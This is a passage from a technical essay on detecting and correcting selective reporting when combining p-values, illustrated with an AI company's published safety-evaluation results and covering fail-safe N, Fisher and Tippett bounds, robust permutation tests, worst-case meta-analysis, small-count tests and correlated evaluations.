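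Defenders of the fail-safe N reply that critics have misread it. Rosenthal wrote that "no definitive solution to the problem is available" and offered the fail-safe N as a tolerance, the amount of null evidence a finding could absorb before losing significance. Rosenberg (2005), in *The File-Drawer Problem Revisited*, says that the calculation neither identifies publication bias nor accounts for it. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (2021) likewise treats it as a quick check of robustness.

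This defence works for future tests but not for tests that the company has already seen and set aside. If an outside evaluator runs new evaluations of a model that is exactly at the limit and publishes them all, their z-scores will average zero, and it will take about 18 of them to cancel the three reported results. Rosenthal's abstract describes a tolerance for "filed and future null results", but the formula suits only the future ones. Scargle adds that even if someone found the unreported results and the effect survived, the analyst would still have to explain how a biased sample had been selected from the whole.

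The number also depends heavily on how the results are combined. Rosenberg gives larger tests more weight. If the three reported results came from 100, 400 and 2,500 prompts, it would take about 9,000 hidden prompts with an average result of zero to overturn the weighted result. That could be nine evaluations of average size instead of 17, or a single large one. In one of Rosenberg's examples, 71 studies of genetic variation have a fail-safe N of 8,473 by Rosenthal's formula, but 8 in a model that lets the true effect differ between studies.

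Fragkos and colleagues think the fail-safe N can be trustworthy if the cut-off is stricter. For 50 results, they raise it from 260 to 467. They assume that published z-scores follow a half-normal distribution, which is the positive half of the normal curve. But z-scores follow that distribution when there is no effect and every test with a negative z-score goes unreported. Under this assumption, the fail-safe N of 50 published results averages about 545, which exceeds 467 even though the effect is zero and only about 50 tests are unreported.

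### A bound when the number of tests is known

Suppose the company discloses that it ran N tests in all, but not what the unpublished ones found. Fisher's method then gives a bound that holds however the company chose which results to report. The reader sets each unpublished test's p-value to 1, the worst case, which adds −2 ln 1 = 0 to the sum.

Let X be Fisher's sum over the published results and X_all the sum over all N. No p-value can make a negative contribution, so X is at most X_all, whichever results the company chose to publish. Under the global null, X_all follows a chi-squared distribution with 2N degrees of freedom, and therefore

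P(X ≥ x) ≤ P(X_all ≥ x) = P(χ² with 2N degrees of freedom ≥ x).

The reader calculates the sum from the published results as usual but compares it with the distribution for all N tests. The sum for the three reported results is still 30.85. The combined p-value is 0.030 if the company ran nine tests and 0.057 if it ran ten. The result therefore remains significant at the 5 per cent level if there are six unreported tests, but not if there are seven.

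Stouffer's method has no such bound. A p-value of 1 corresponds to a z-score of minus infinity, so one hidden test could cancel any amount of published evidence. Added to the three reported results, one hidden test with a z-score of −4.18 would bring the combined result to the edge of significance. A model exactly at the limit would score that badly only about once in 70,000 tests, but a model far worse than the limit could do so routinely.

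Fisher's bound is conservative because it assumes that hidden tests add nothing to the sum, whereas a test of a true null adds 2 on average. The same argument works for any method that meets Birnbaum's monotonicity condition and gives a finite answer when a p-value is 1. The truncated product method with a cut-off of 0.05 and Tippett's method, which uses only the smallest p-value, both qualify and give much better bounds on these results.

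| Tests run in all | Fisher | Truncated product | Tippett |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000027 | 0.000012 | 0.0030 |
| 9 | 0.030 | 0.0008 | 0.0090 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.0011 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| 30 | over 0.99 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| 50 | over 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.049 |

With Tippett's method, the combined result here stays significant with up to 48 hidden tests because one of the three p-values is 0.001. If all three had been 0.02, the result would not be significant under Tippett's method even with no hidden tests, but under Fisher's method it would stay significant with up to three. The reader still has to choose the method before seeing the results.

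The bound requires the published p-values to be valid and honestly reported, and all N tests, including the unreported ones, to be independent.

The third condition is that the company fixed N without regard to the results. A company can easily violate this even if it publishes every test and states N correctly. Suppose it stops after one evaluation if the p-value is at or below 0.05, and otherwise runs a second and combines the two by Fisher's method. It then rejects a true global null 7.6 per cent of the time. If it were willing to keep adding tests indefinitely, it would be certain to reject eventually. If the company instead committed in advance to running at most nine tests, the reader can avoid this problem by using N = 9, even if the company stopped earlier.

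Knowing N helps much less with tests for danger, because in the worst case an unreported p-value is near 0, and no set of published results could rule that out.

### The reporter and the inspector

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, study the same problem in machine learning, where researchers often test a new algorithm on many datasets and choose which results to show. In their model, a reporter has results on N_A datasets and publishes N_P. Each result is the improvement over an older algorithm and follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The null hypothesis is that μ is zero. The standard p-value comes from the average published improvement multiplied by √N_P, which is Stouffer's statistic.

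The paper's first theorem covers a reporter who tests N_A datasets and publishes only one. If there is no real improvement, the chance of a significant result is 1 − (1 − α)^N_A, the same as for the best of N_A attempts at one evaluation. At the 5 per cent significance level, 14 datasets give a better than even chance and 59 give a 95 per cent chance.

A natural remedy is to demand results on more datasets, and the second theorem proves that this makes matters worse. Take any margin ε between 0 and 1/2, and suppose the reporter publishes at most a fraction 1/2 − ε of the datasets. If N_P is at least as large as both

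ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) and 8 ln(1/α) / ε²,

the reporter can reach significance with probability at least 1 − δ. (The theorem as printed has δ in place of 1 − δ, but the proof gives the stronger figure.) As with Stouffer's method under a fixed reporting rule, the bias stays while the average needed for significance shrinks like 1/√N_P.

With ε = 0.1 and both α and δ at 0.05, the theorem requires about 2,400 published datasets, but far fewer are enough. The best four of ten null results have an average combined z-score of 1.79, which is significant. The reporter can also publish more than half of the results. The theorem's limit of one half comes from its method of proof, which requires every published result to be positive. A reporter who ran 80 tests and hid only the worst eight would reach significance about half the time.

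Komiyama and Maehara then consider a conservative p-value, which assumes that the reporter published the best N_P of the N_A results. It is the probability that the best N_P of N_A null results would have an average at least as high as that of the published ones. They know of no closed formula for it, but simulation can estimate it. This p-value avoids the infinite z-score because it assumes only that the hidden results are no better than the published ones, not that they are infinitely bad.

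The idea carries over to Fisher's method, where the calculation is exact up to a one-dimensional integral. If the three reported results were the best three of 20, the conservative combined p-value is about 0.006, compared with 0.85 from the cruder bound. It stays below 0.05 up to about 54 tests. This calculation is valid only if the company fixed the number of results it would publish before seeing them. The cruder bound would still hold if the company could choose to publish two or five after looking.

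Komiyama and Maehara object to the conservative p-value because the reader needs to know N_A and because an honest reporter needs a much larger improvement to reach significance. Suppose the reporter publishes ten datasets out of 30 without looking at the results. By a normal approximation, the average improvement must reach about 1.45 standard deviations to be significant by the conservative p-value, compared with 0.52 by the standard one. Their third theorem gives a general condition under which an honest reporter will probably fail to reach significance. At δ = 0.05, however, the condition covers real improvements only if the reporter publishes fewer than about one dataset in twenty.

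Another defence is to require a minimum improvement, so that the null hypothesis becomes μ = μ_gap instead of μ = 0. The fourth theorem gives a value of μ_gap large enough to stop a reporter with no real improvement from claiming one:

μ_gap ≥ 3√(2 ln(1/δ)) + 7√(2 ln(e·N_A/N_P)) + π/(2N_P).

For ten datasets out of 30 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 22 standard deviations, which no real algorithm could achieve. The constants are very loose, and a direct approximation puts the necessary margin at about 0.9. But the required margin still grows as the published share shrinks, and a high margin also rejects smaller real improvements.

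Komiyama and Maehara therefore prefer to check the report after publication. An inspector draws N_I new datasets from the same population, runs the algorithm on all of them and compares the two averages:

Z = (published average − inspector's average) / √(1/N_P + 1/N_I).

If the published average is significantly higher, the inspector concludes that the reporter selected the results. The inspector doesn't need to know N_A or the reporting rule. The fifth theorem combines this check with a minimum improvement, or margin. When the inspector draws as many datasets as the reporter published and all error rates are 5 per cent, a margin of 3.97/√N_P ensures that the inspector catches a false claim at least 95 per cent of the time. This margin is 1.26 for ten datasets and 0.40 for 100, though a direct calculation shows that 0.74 is enough for ten. The margin shrinks as N_P grows, so more published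 results now help the reader.

One test of the inspector used 66 real datasets for sorting items into two classes. It compared logistic regression, a simple standard method, with gradient boosting trees, which did better on average. The reporter set out to show the opposite and published only the results from the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression. These gave a standard p-value of 0.0026, which looks like strong evidence for the false claim. The inspector then drew five of the 66 datasets at random, and comparing their results with the published ones exposed the selection in 959 of 1,000 repetitions. The conservative p-value would not have supported the false claim either, because the five published results average about 1.25 standard deviations, while the best five of 66 null results would normally average about 1.8.

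The experiment favoured the inspector, because the truth contradicted the claim and the reporter had picked the most extreme 8 per cent of the results. In simulations where the variance of the results was unknown, false claims were easier to make and harder to detect. One reason is that selected results lie close together, which makes the published average look more precise than it is.

An inspector could check the three reported results, whose z-scores average 2.49, in the same way. If an outside evaluator ran three new evaluations of the same sizes, the reported z-scores would be significantly higher at the 5 per cent level whenever the new ones averaged below about 1.15. For a model exactly at the limit, that would happen about 98 per cent of the time. For a model better than the limit, with an expected z-score of 1, it would still happen about 60 per cent of the time, so the inspector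 would often find exaggeration in a report whose conclusion was correct.

The comparison only works if the new evaluations come from the same population as the company's. This is realistic for prompts drawn from a common pool, but much harder to achieve with a refusal test, a hacking exercise and a laboratory protocol, because nobody has defined a population from which all three are a sample. An evaluator with unselected results can also test the model's safety on those alone, so that the company's omissions don't affect the answer.

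## Tests that hold under an unknown reporting rule

Threshold corrections such as p-curve require knowing the reporting rule, and the bounds in the previous section require knowing how many tests the company ran. An outside reader may know neither, but usually knows how many prompts each published evaluation used. *A robust P-value for treatment effect in meta analysis with publication bias* (Copas and Malley, 2007) uses this kind of information to construct a p-value that is valid for every reporting rule s(p).

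### Shuffling the z-scores

Let θ be the true effect, defined as the limit minus the model's failure rate, and suppose it is the same in every evaluation. Let xᵢ be the precision of evaluation i, defined as one divided by its standard error. The z-score zᵢ is then normal with mean θxᵢ and variance 1. When all evaluations use the same limit, precision is proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

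If θ is zero, every z-score is standard normal, regardless of the evaluation's precision. A company that selects results by p-value changes the distribution of the published z-scores, but in the same way for large and small evaluations. The published z-scores are therefore independent draws from a single unknown distribution, and every way of assigning them to the published evaluations is equally likely. If θ is positive, higher z-scores tend to belong to more precise evaluations.

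The test calculates Σxᵢzᵢ, then shuffles the z-scores among the evaluations and recalculates the sum. The p-value is the share of all k! arrangements whose sum is at least as large as the one observed. When k is large, a random sample of shuffles is enough.

The reporting rule cancels even if θ is not zero. The joint density of the published results is proportional to

∏ s(pᵢ) φ(zᵢ) × exp(θ Σxᵢzᵢ),

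and shuffling the z-scores leaves the product on the left unchanged. Which arrangements are more likely depends only on θ. If the model is worse than the limit by the same margin everywhere, θ is negative and large sums become less likely, so the test is conservative.

Suppose again that the three reported results, with p-values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02, came from 100, 400 and 2,500 prompts. The p-values increase with the size of the evaluation, so all six arrangements have a sum at least as large as the observed one, and the test's p-value is 1. If the order were reversed, the test's p-value would be 1/6, or 0.17. The test can never reach the 5 per cent level with three results, and with four it can do so only in the most favourable of the 24 arrangements.

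For larger collections, Copas and Malley derive a shortcut from the correlation r between z-score and precision:

p ≈ Φ(−r√(k − 1)).

This is almost the same as fitting a straight line to the z-scores plotted against precision and testing its slope. Egger's test, a common check for publication bias, tests the line's intercept. A standard meta-analysis forces the line through the origin, so uniformly high z-scores count as evidence of an effect. The robust test also fits an intercept, so uniformly high z-scores raise the intercept instead of the slope.

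### Passive smoking

Copas and Malley apply the test to 37 studies of lung cancer in non-smokers exposed to other people's smoke. The standard analysis estimates the logarithm of the relative risk at 0.184 (standard error 0.038), which is a 20 per cent higher risk and nearly five standard errors from zero. But the correlation between z-score and precision is only 0.0038, and 10,000 random shuffles give a robust p-value of 0.495. Copas and Malley conclude that allowing for selection by p-value has "completely destroyed the evidence in these data".

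The p-value of 0.495 means that these 37 results, taken alone, could have come from selection without any effect, but it does not show that passive smoking is harmless. The test had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect. By Copas and Malley's power formula, it would have rejected the null about 73 per cent of the time if the true effect were 0.184 and no study were missing. Egger's test gives a p-value of 0.021, which is some evidence of selection.

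Other evidence remains significant under the robust test. Across 22 trials that gave heart attack patients streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, the robust p-value for lower mortality is 0.00027, compared with about 10⁻¹⁴ in the standard analysis.

### What the test costs

The robust test has power only when evaluations differ in precision. If a company runs the same number of prompts on every evaluation, say 1,000, every shuffle gives the same sum and the p-value is 1, however strong the results are.

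In other cases the loss depends on γ, the standard deviation of the precisions divided by their mean. Without selection, a real effect moves the robust statistic only γ/√(1 + γ²) times as far as it moves the standard one. Where the standard test has 80 per cent power, the robust test has about 31 per cent for the smoking studies, whose γ is 0.54, and 55 per cent for the streptokinase trials, whose γ is 1.10. Even a company that runs half its evaluations on 100 prompts and half on 10,000 has a γ of only 0.82.

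The test can also reject too often or too rarely when selection depends on precision as well as on the p-value, a possibility Copas and Malley acknowledge. Suppose a company publishes five small evaluations regardless of the outcome but publishes large ones only when they are significant. If the model is exactly at the limit, the five large evaluations it publishes will have much higher z-scores than the small ones, and the test will almost always reject. If the company instead publishes every large evaluation but hides small ones that are not significant, the test is conservative.

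The test's other weakness is that it assumes a common effect, and there is no reason to expect refusal tests and hacking exercises to share one. Suppose a model is exactly at the limit on two large evaluations and far worse on two small ones, where its z-scores average −5. Even if every result is published, the four z-scores will rise in exact order of precision about a quarter of the time, so the test rejects five times as often as it should.

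### Judging a claim by its unfavourable results

A reader can also discard every result that a company would want to publish. Mathur (2024), in *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis*, calls a result affirmative if it is significant and points in the desired direction. Mathur proposes an ordinary meta-analysis of only the non-affirmative results.

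The reasoning comes from survey weighting. If affirmative results are η times as likely to be published as the others, each published non-affirmative result must stand in for the missing ones and should count η times as much. (In the notation of the earlier sections, η is 1/w.) Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, write the corrected estimate as

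(A + ηN) / (a + ηn),

where A and N are the sums of the affirmative and non-affirmative effects, each multiplied by its squared precision, and a and n are the sums of those weights. As η grows without limit, the estimate approaches N/n, the average of the non-affirmative results. If that average still points in the desired direction, no amount of this kind of selection can bring the estimate to zero. If it points the other way, the estimate reaches zero at η = −A/N.

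In Mathur and VanderWeele's example, 75 studies of violent video games and aggression give a pooled correlation of 0.15. The 27 non-affirmative studies alone give 0.08, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.11, so the correlation is smaller but still positive. Mathur's medical examples are mixed. In 99 trials of lumbar puncture, atraumatic needles, whose tips are shaped to do less damage, halve the risk of headache compared with conventional needles, and the 68 non-affirmative trials still show a 29 per cent reduction. In a meta-analysis of a class of cancer drugs, removing the 22 affirmative estimates out of 50 changes the hazard ratio from 0.82 to 1.03, which leaves no sign of a benefit. Across a sample of meta-analyses from several disciplines, the worst-case estimate kept its direction 66 per cent of the time, and its confidence interval excluded zero effect 25 per cent of the time.

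The same idea works with p-values. Suppose the company had published two more tests for safety, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.12. A sceptical reader sets aside the three significant results and combines only these two. Stouffer's method gives 0.034 and Fisher's gives 0.054. These non-significant results are some evidence that the model is better than the limit, even if the company hid nineteen of every twenty such results, provided it did not favour the better ones when choosing which to publish.

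That proviso is the method's main assumption, and a company could easily violate it. Suppose the company hides every result in which the model did worse than the limit, so that all the published p-values are at or below 0.5. If the model is exactly at the limit, its published non-significant results then have an average z-score of 0.66. With ten of these results, Stouffer's method rejects about 84 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than the 94 per cent for ten published results when the reader keeps the significant ones.

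The three reported results are all affirmative, so a reader who discards such results has nothing left. How suspicious an all-affirmative report should look depends on the size of the evaluations. A model with a true failure rate of 3 per cent, tested against a limit of 5 per cent on 5,000 prompts, will pass practically every time, and an honest company would have no unfavourable results to report. On 100 prompts the same model passes only about a fifth of the time, so fewer than one in a hundred reports would show three passes out of three. Demanding unfavourable results from every company would penalise the ones that ran the largest tests.

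A less extreme analysis needs a plausible value of η. Mathur and VanderWeele estimated it in 58 meta-analyses and found an average of 1.17, with 95 per cent of the true values below about 3.5. The antidepressant trials described earlier imply a value near 8. Mathur and VanderWeele suspect that their average is low because meta-analysts seek out results that papers report only in passing or that authors supply on request. Nobody routinely does this for a company's internal evaluations, so 1.17 is a poor benchmark for them.

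### Fixing the share published

Instead of a value for η, the reader can assume a value for q, the share of tests that the company would publish if the global null were true, and then look for the worst reporting rule consistent with it. For single p-values the answer is simple. The density of a published null p-value is s(p)/q, and s(p) is a probability, so the density can never exceed 1/q. Therefore

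P(p ≤ t | published) ≤ t/q,

and dividing each published p-value by q gives a valid p-value whatever the reporting rule. The worst rule is a sharp cut-off at p = q. This gives the earlier table of assumed thresholds a second reading, because each threshold can also stand for a share published under an unknown rule. For the three reported results, the lowest threshold at which Fisher's method still rejected, 0.048, now corresponds to publishing three tests out of about 62.

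If the company discloses that it ran 20 tests, the natural estimate of q is 3/20, or 0.15, and Fisher's method gives 0.0034. The exact calculation for the best three of 20 gave about 0.006, which is larger because 3/20 is only an estimate of q. The company's earlier models are a poor source for q because, if those models were safe, even a company that hides every failure would have published most of its tests.

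Pooled effect sizes are harder to treat because they give more weight to precise studies. Henmi, Copas and Eguchi (2006), in *Confidence Intervals and P-values for Meta Analysis with Publication Bias*, assume only that large studies are, on average, at least as likely to be published as small ones. An earlier result by Copas and Jackson shows that the bias of the pooled estimate is then at most

(Σxᵢ / Σxᵢ²) × φ(Φ⁻¹(q)) / q.

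The last factor is the average z-score of null results in the top share q. It is 0.80 if half the studies are published and 2.06 if one in twenty is. Henmi and colleagues extend this to confidence intervals and p-values, and increase the assumed number of missing studies until the result is no longer significant.

In 14 trials of steroids given before premature births, the treatment appeared to cut infant deaths by almost 40 per cent, with a p-value of 0.00005. Thirteen unpublished trials could make that result non-significant. For the 37 smoking studies, it would take 19 unpublished studies, so the finding stays significant if at least about two-thirds of the studies were published. Henmi and colleagues thought 19 missing studies of comparable size "rather extreme" and kept the conclusion, but warned that the risk was probably exaggerated.

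The robust p-value of 0.495 for the same studies is compatible with Henmi and colleagues' conclusion because Copas and Malley's test allows any number of missing studies, while that conclusion depends on a judgement that few are missing. Epidemiologists can make that judgement because a study takes years and leaves traces. Outsiders have no such basis for judging how many automated evaluations a company left unreported.

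The assumption about large studies can also fail when publication depends on the p-value and true effects vary between studies, as Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models*. A large evaluation of something the model does badly will almost certainly expose the failure, while a small one may miss it by chance. A company that publishes only passes can therefore end up publishing a smaller share of its large evaluations than of its small ones. Hu and colleagues calculate wider bounds that allow for this. In most of their simulations, the new interval was one to three times as long as the original.

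### Selective reporting that leaves no trace

All these methods need some assumption about what the company hid. The published results may show signs of selection, such as a jump in their number just below p = 0.05, but they can't always be used to check the assumption. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2026) proves that some kinds of selection leave no sign, however many results are published.

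In the central example, true effects vary between evaluations. Let H be the true effect in standard errors, positive when the model is better than the limit, and suppose that H follows a standard normal distribution, so the model is worse than the limit in half the evaluations. The z-score is H plus independent standard normal noise. The company looks at each z-score, works out the probability that H is positive, and publishes the result with exactly that probability. By Bayes' rule, the density of the published z-scores is proportional to

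f(z) × P(H ≥ 0 | z) = ∫₀^∞ φ(z − h) φ(h) dh.

The right-hand side is also, up to the same constant, the density we would get if every true effect were positive and the company published everything. The published results therefore have the same distribution in both cases, even though in the first case a third of them come from evaluations in which the model is worse than the limit.

A short calculation confirms the figure of 1/3. Given z, the probability that H is positive is u = Φ(z/√2). Since z has variance 2, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The company publishes with probability u, which averages 1/2. The probability that it publishes and the true effect is negative is u(1 − u), which averages 1/6. The share of published results whose true effect is negative is therefore (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3.

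The company in this example publishes results that it has good reason to believe and drops those it doubts, which is not outrageous behavior. Its published z-scores average 0.80, while all its z-scores average zero, and no test applied to the published ones can reveal the difference. Knowing the standard errors does not necessarily help, because Faridani constructs a similar rule under which the published estimates and their standard errors, taken together, look as if every result had been reported.

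Reporting only the better of two attempts can also be impossible to detect from the published z-scores. If true effects are standard normal, each published z-score is the true effect plus the larger of two standard normal noise terms. An honest company would produce the same distribution of z-scores if its true effects were distributed like the larger of two standard normal variables. This kind of selection can be detected if the model is exactly at the limit everywhere, because the published z-scores then vary too little. Noise alone gives honest z-scores a variance of at least 1, while the best of eight independent attempts has a variance of only 0.37. The three reported z-scores have a sample variance of 0.29, but three honest z-scores with the same true effect would have a sample variance that low or lower a quarter of the time.

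A clean-looking set of published p-values is therefore weak evidence of honest reporting. Faridani also concludes that the published statistics alone are not enough to put an upper limit on how much selection has exaggerated the effects. A limit is possible with outside information, and Faridani cites one from Copas and Jackson that requires knowing the share of results published.

Suspicious patterns are more informative than clean ones. A sharp reporting threshold always produces a jump that honest reporting cannot, and Faridani's test will detect every detectable kind of selection if the sample is large enough. It found distortions in a set of 19,155 test statistics from leading economics journals and none in a set of 17,680 from large medical trials. But the sample needed can be very large. When true effects vary over a range, no valid test has useful power if the share of selectively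 reported results is only about 1/√n, where n is the number published. For a company with 100 published results, that is on the order of one result in ten.

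## Small counts and shared graders in AI evaluations

The calculations so far assume that each published p-value is valid and that the tests are independent. AI evaluations usually produce a count of failures, which is often zero, and several evaluations of one model may share prompts or a grader. Small counts tend to make the combined p-value too large, and shared prompts or graders tend to make it too small, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

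### A clean run

Suppose a model gets through all n prompts of a test for safety without a failure. If its true failure rate is exactly the limit r and the prompts are independent, the probability of this is

p = (1 − r)ⁿ.

No result is more extreme than zero failures, so the p-value is the probability of zero failures when the true rate is r. If the true rate is above r, zero failures are even less likely, so the test is valid.

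With r at 1 per cent, 298 clean prompts give a p-value just above 0.05 and 299 give 0.0495, so the test needs 299 to reject at the 5 per cent level. In general it needs about 3/r, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. It needs 59 clean prompts for a limit of 5 per cent and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1 per cent.

If the model fails on f of the n prompts, the p-value is the probability of f or fewer failures at the limit:

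p = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to f,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of n. Allowing one failure raises the number of prompts needed at r = 1 per cent from 299 to 473.

These are minimum sizes, and a model that meets the limit will often fail a test that small. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure.

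### Pool the counts where possible

Suppose a company runs five evaluations of 100 prompts each to test whether a model's failure rate is below 1 per cent, and the model never fails. Each evaluation has a p-value of 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366. Fisher's method combines the five into a p-value of 0.44 and Stouffer's into 0.22, so neither gives much evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. But pooling all 500 prompts into a single test gives a p-value of 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0066.

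The table shows the same 500 clean prompts divided in different ways.

| Evaluations | Prompts in each | p-value of each | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| 2 | 250 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

A p-value of 0.366 counts as a mediocre result in both methods because a continuous test would often produce a lower one, but it is the lowest that a test with 100 prompts can produce. It adds 2.01 to Fisher's sum, almost exactly the average under the null, so Fisher's method would need more than 100,000 such evaluations to reject the null. Stouffer's method would need 24, and pooling the counts would need only three.

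The pooled p-value also equals the product of the five p-values. This product is an exact p-value because each of the five is the smallest its evaluation can produce, whereas the product of continuous p-values is too small to be a valid p-value. The three reported results could also be from clean runs. Against a limit of 5 per cent, clean runs of 135, 90 and 76 prompts give p-values of almost exactly 0.001, 0.01 and 0.02. Pooling them gives 301 clean prompts and a p-value of 0.0000002, compared with 0.000027 from Fisher's method.

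The pooled result is also evidence that the average of the five failure rates is below 1 per cent, which is a stronger conclusion than that at least one of them is. If the average were 1 per cent or more, the probability of no failures in 500 prompts would be at most 0.0066 however the rates differed, because the product of the terms (1 − rᵢ) is largest, for a given average, when the rates are equal.

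A reader who has the counts is better off pooling them than combining the p-values. If the limits differ between evaluations and every run is clean, multiplying the p-values still gives the exact combined p-value. But pooling doesn't protect against selective reporting. A model exactly at the limit produces a clean run of 100 prompts 37 per cent of the time, so a company could get five clean runs to report from about 14 attempts.

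### Adjusting discrete p-values

Some evaluations have no common count to pool, for example when one reports failures and another reports an expert's grades on a five-point scale. Contador and Wu offer an adjustment for such cases. A clean run of 100 prompts takes the place of every continuous p-value between 0 and 0.366, so they replace its contribution to Fisher's sum with the average contribution over that interval:

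2 − 2 ln 0.366 = 4.01.

A result in the middle of the range contributes the average of −2 ln p over the interval between its own p-value and the next smaller one. This keeps the mean contribution under the null at 2 but reduces the variance from 4 to about 2.47 for these evaluations. Contador and Wu therefore compare the adjusted sum with a gamma distribution that has the right mean and variance. The gamma family includes the chi-squared distribution as a special case. For Stouffer's method, they average the z-scores in the same way and use a normal distribution with a smaller variance.

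For the five clean runs, the adjusted Fisher's method gives about 0.009 and the adjusted Stouffer's about 0.006. Both are close to the exact 0.0066. Stouffer's value is slightly too small, which can happen because the reference distributions are approximations. In Contador and Wu's simulations with one kind of count data, the false rejection rate was sometimes slightly above or below the stated level for small collections of p-values, and came close to it once there were more than about ten.

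They use the share of the original variance that remains after the adjustment as a guide to choosing a method, with a higher share indicating a better approximation. For clean runs of 100 prompts at a 1 per cent limit, the share is 62 per cent for Fisher's method and 85 per cent for Stouffer's. They also simulated a similar case, in which a test produces its smallest possible p-value 40 per cent of the time. Fisher's method had the least accurate false rejection rate of the five methods they compared in that case.

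An older remedy is to draw a random number between 0 and 0.366 and use it as the p-value, which makes the p-value exactly uniform. Contador and Wu reject this method because the same data can then lead to different decisions. It would be especially unsuitable for self-reported results, since a company could keep drawing until it got a p-value it wanted.

### Counts and the reporting threshold

Dividing each published p-value by a reporting threshold of 0.05 may not work for counts, because there are gaps between the possible p-values. With a failure-rate limit of 1 per cent and an evaluation of 460 prompts, a run with no failures has a p-value of 0.0098, and a single failure raises it to 0.055. The only p-value the company can publish is therefore 0.0098, which becomes 0.196 when divided by 0.05.

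Every published pass has a p-value of 0.196, whether the model is safe or exactly at the limit. Stouffer's method combines three of these p-values into 0.07 and four into 0.044, so with four published passes it always rejects a true global null at the 5% level. Fisher's method always does so with nine published passes.

The correction is to divide the published p-value by the largest p-value that the evaluation could have produced at or below the threshold. For 460 prompts, both are 0.0098, so the conditional p-value is 1. This is right because the company would not have published any other result. At a limit of 1 per cent, the same applies to every evaluation with 299 to 472 prompts. Results from larger evaluations keep some information. With 1,000 prompts, up to four failures count as a pass, and four failures have a p-value of 0.029. A published result with three failures has a p-value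 of 0.010, which becomes 0.35 after the correction. Dividing by 0.05 would have given 0.20.

If the three reported evaluations found no failures in 135, 90 and 76 prompts respectively, the first could have been published with up to two failures, and its conditional p-value is 0.030. The second and third could have been published only with no failures, so their conditional p-values are 1. Fisher's method combines the three into 0.32, which is needlessly conservative because the two values of 1 could never have been smaller. A reader can drop those two evaluations, since their sizes alone show that they are uninformative, and use the 0.030.

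### Prompts that are not independent

The formula (1 − r)ⁿ treats the prompts as independent draws from a large population, but test sets are often built differently. Suppose 500 prompts consist of 50 requests, each worded in ten ways, and the model fails either on every wording of a request or on none. A run with no failures then provides only 50 independent results, and its p-value is 0.61 instead of 0.0066. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

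*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) studies performance measures calculated from clustered data of this kind. They argue that reporting a single figure without its uncertainty was tolerable when people used evaluations for informal comparison, but no longer is when the result decides whether a model meets a required standard. Omitting the uncertainty matters more when results are pooled, because pooling relies entirely on the total number of prompts.

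Evaluations can also depend on each other. If two evaluations of equal size share 30 per cent of their prompts, and each shared prompt has the same outcome in both, their z-scores have a correlation of 0.3. Testing two versions of a model on one set of prompts also produces correlated z-scores if both versions tend to fail on the same prompts.

For k z-scores with a common correlation ρ, the sum has variance k + k(k − 1)ρ instead of k. Stouffer's Z then has variance 1 + (k − 1)ρ, while its critical value remains 1.645. With ten tests and ρ = 0.3, the variance is 3.7 and the false rejection rate at the 5 per cent level is

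1 − Φ(1.645/√3.7) ≈ 0.20.

| Correlation | 3 tests | 10 tests | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7% | 12% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 24% | 41% |

Correlation widens the distribution of Stouffer's Z without moving its centre, so the false rejection rate never exceeds 50 per cent. Selective reporting can push the rate to 100 per cent because it moves the centre. Correlation affects Fisher's method somewhat less in this example, giving a false rejection rate of about 15 per cent for ten tests at ρ = 0.3.

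### Corrections for correlated tests

If the correlations are known, correcting Stouffer's method is easy. The reader divides the sum of the z-scores by its true standard deviation:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √(k + 2Σρᵢⱼ),

where the sum under the root runs over all pairs of tests. If the three reported results had correlations of 0.3, Z would fall from 4.31 to 3.41 and the combined p-value would rise from 0.000008 to 0.0003.

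The corresponding correction for Fisher's method is Brown's method. Correlation leaves the average of Fisher's sum X at 2k but raises its variance above 4k. Brown's method approximates the distribution of X by a chi-squared variable with f degrees of freedom multiplied by a constant c, chosen so that the mean and variance are right:

c = Var(X) / 4k and f = 8k² / Var(X).

The reader then compares X/c with a chi-squared distribution with f degrees of freedom. For one-sided tests with a correlation of 0.3, each pair of terms has a covariance of about 1.04. The variance for the three reported results is 12 + 6 × 1.04, or about 18.3, which makes c about 1.52 and f about 3.9. Dividing Fisher's sum of 30.85 by c gives 20.3, and the combined p-value rises from 0.000027 to about 0.0004.

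Geneticists have tested these corrections thoroughly, because neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, which makes their tests correlated. In *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) simulated a trait unrelated to any gene and tested it against 30,910 genes, 1,000 times each. Brown's method rejected at the stated 5 per cent rate on average and varied least from gene to gene. The correction to Stouffer's method rejected slightly too often. Replacing the number of tests with a smaller "effective" number, another popular approach, did not bring Fisher's or Stouffer's method close enough to 5 per cent. Brown's method did worse when Cinar and Viechtbauer used the one-sided formula with two-sided p-values.

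A reader would need the model's result on each prompt to estimate the correlations in AI evaluations, because there is no reference population in which to look them up, as there is in genetics.

### When the correlations are unknown

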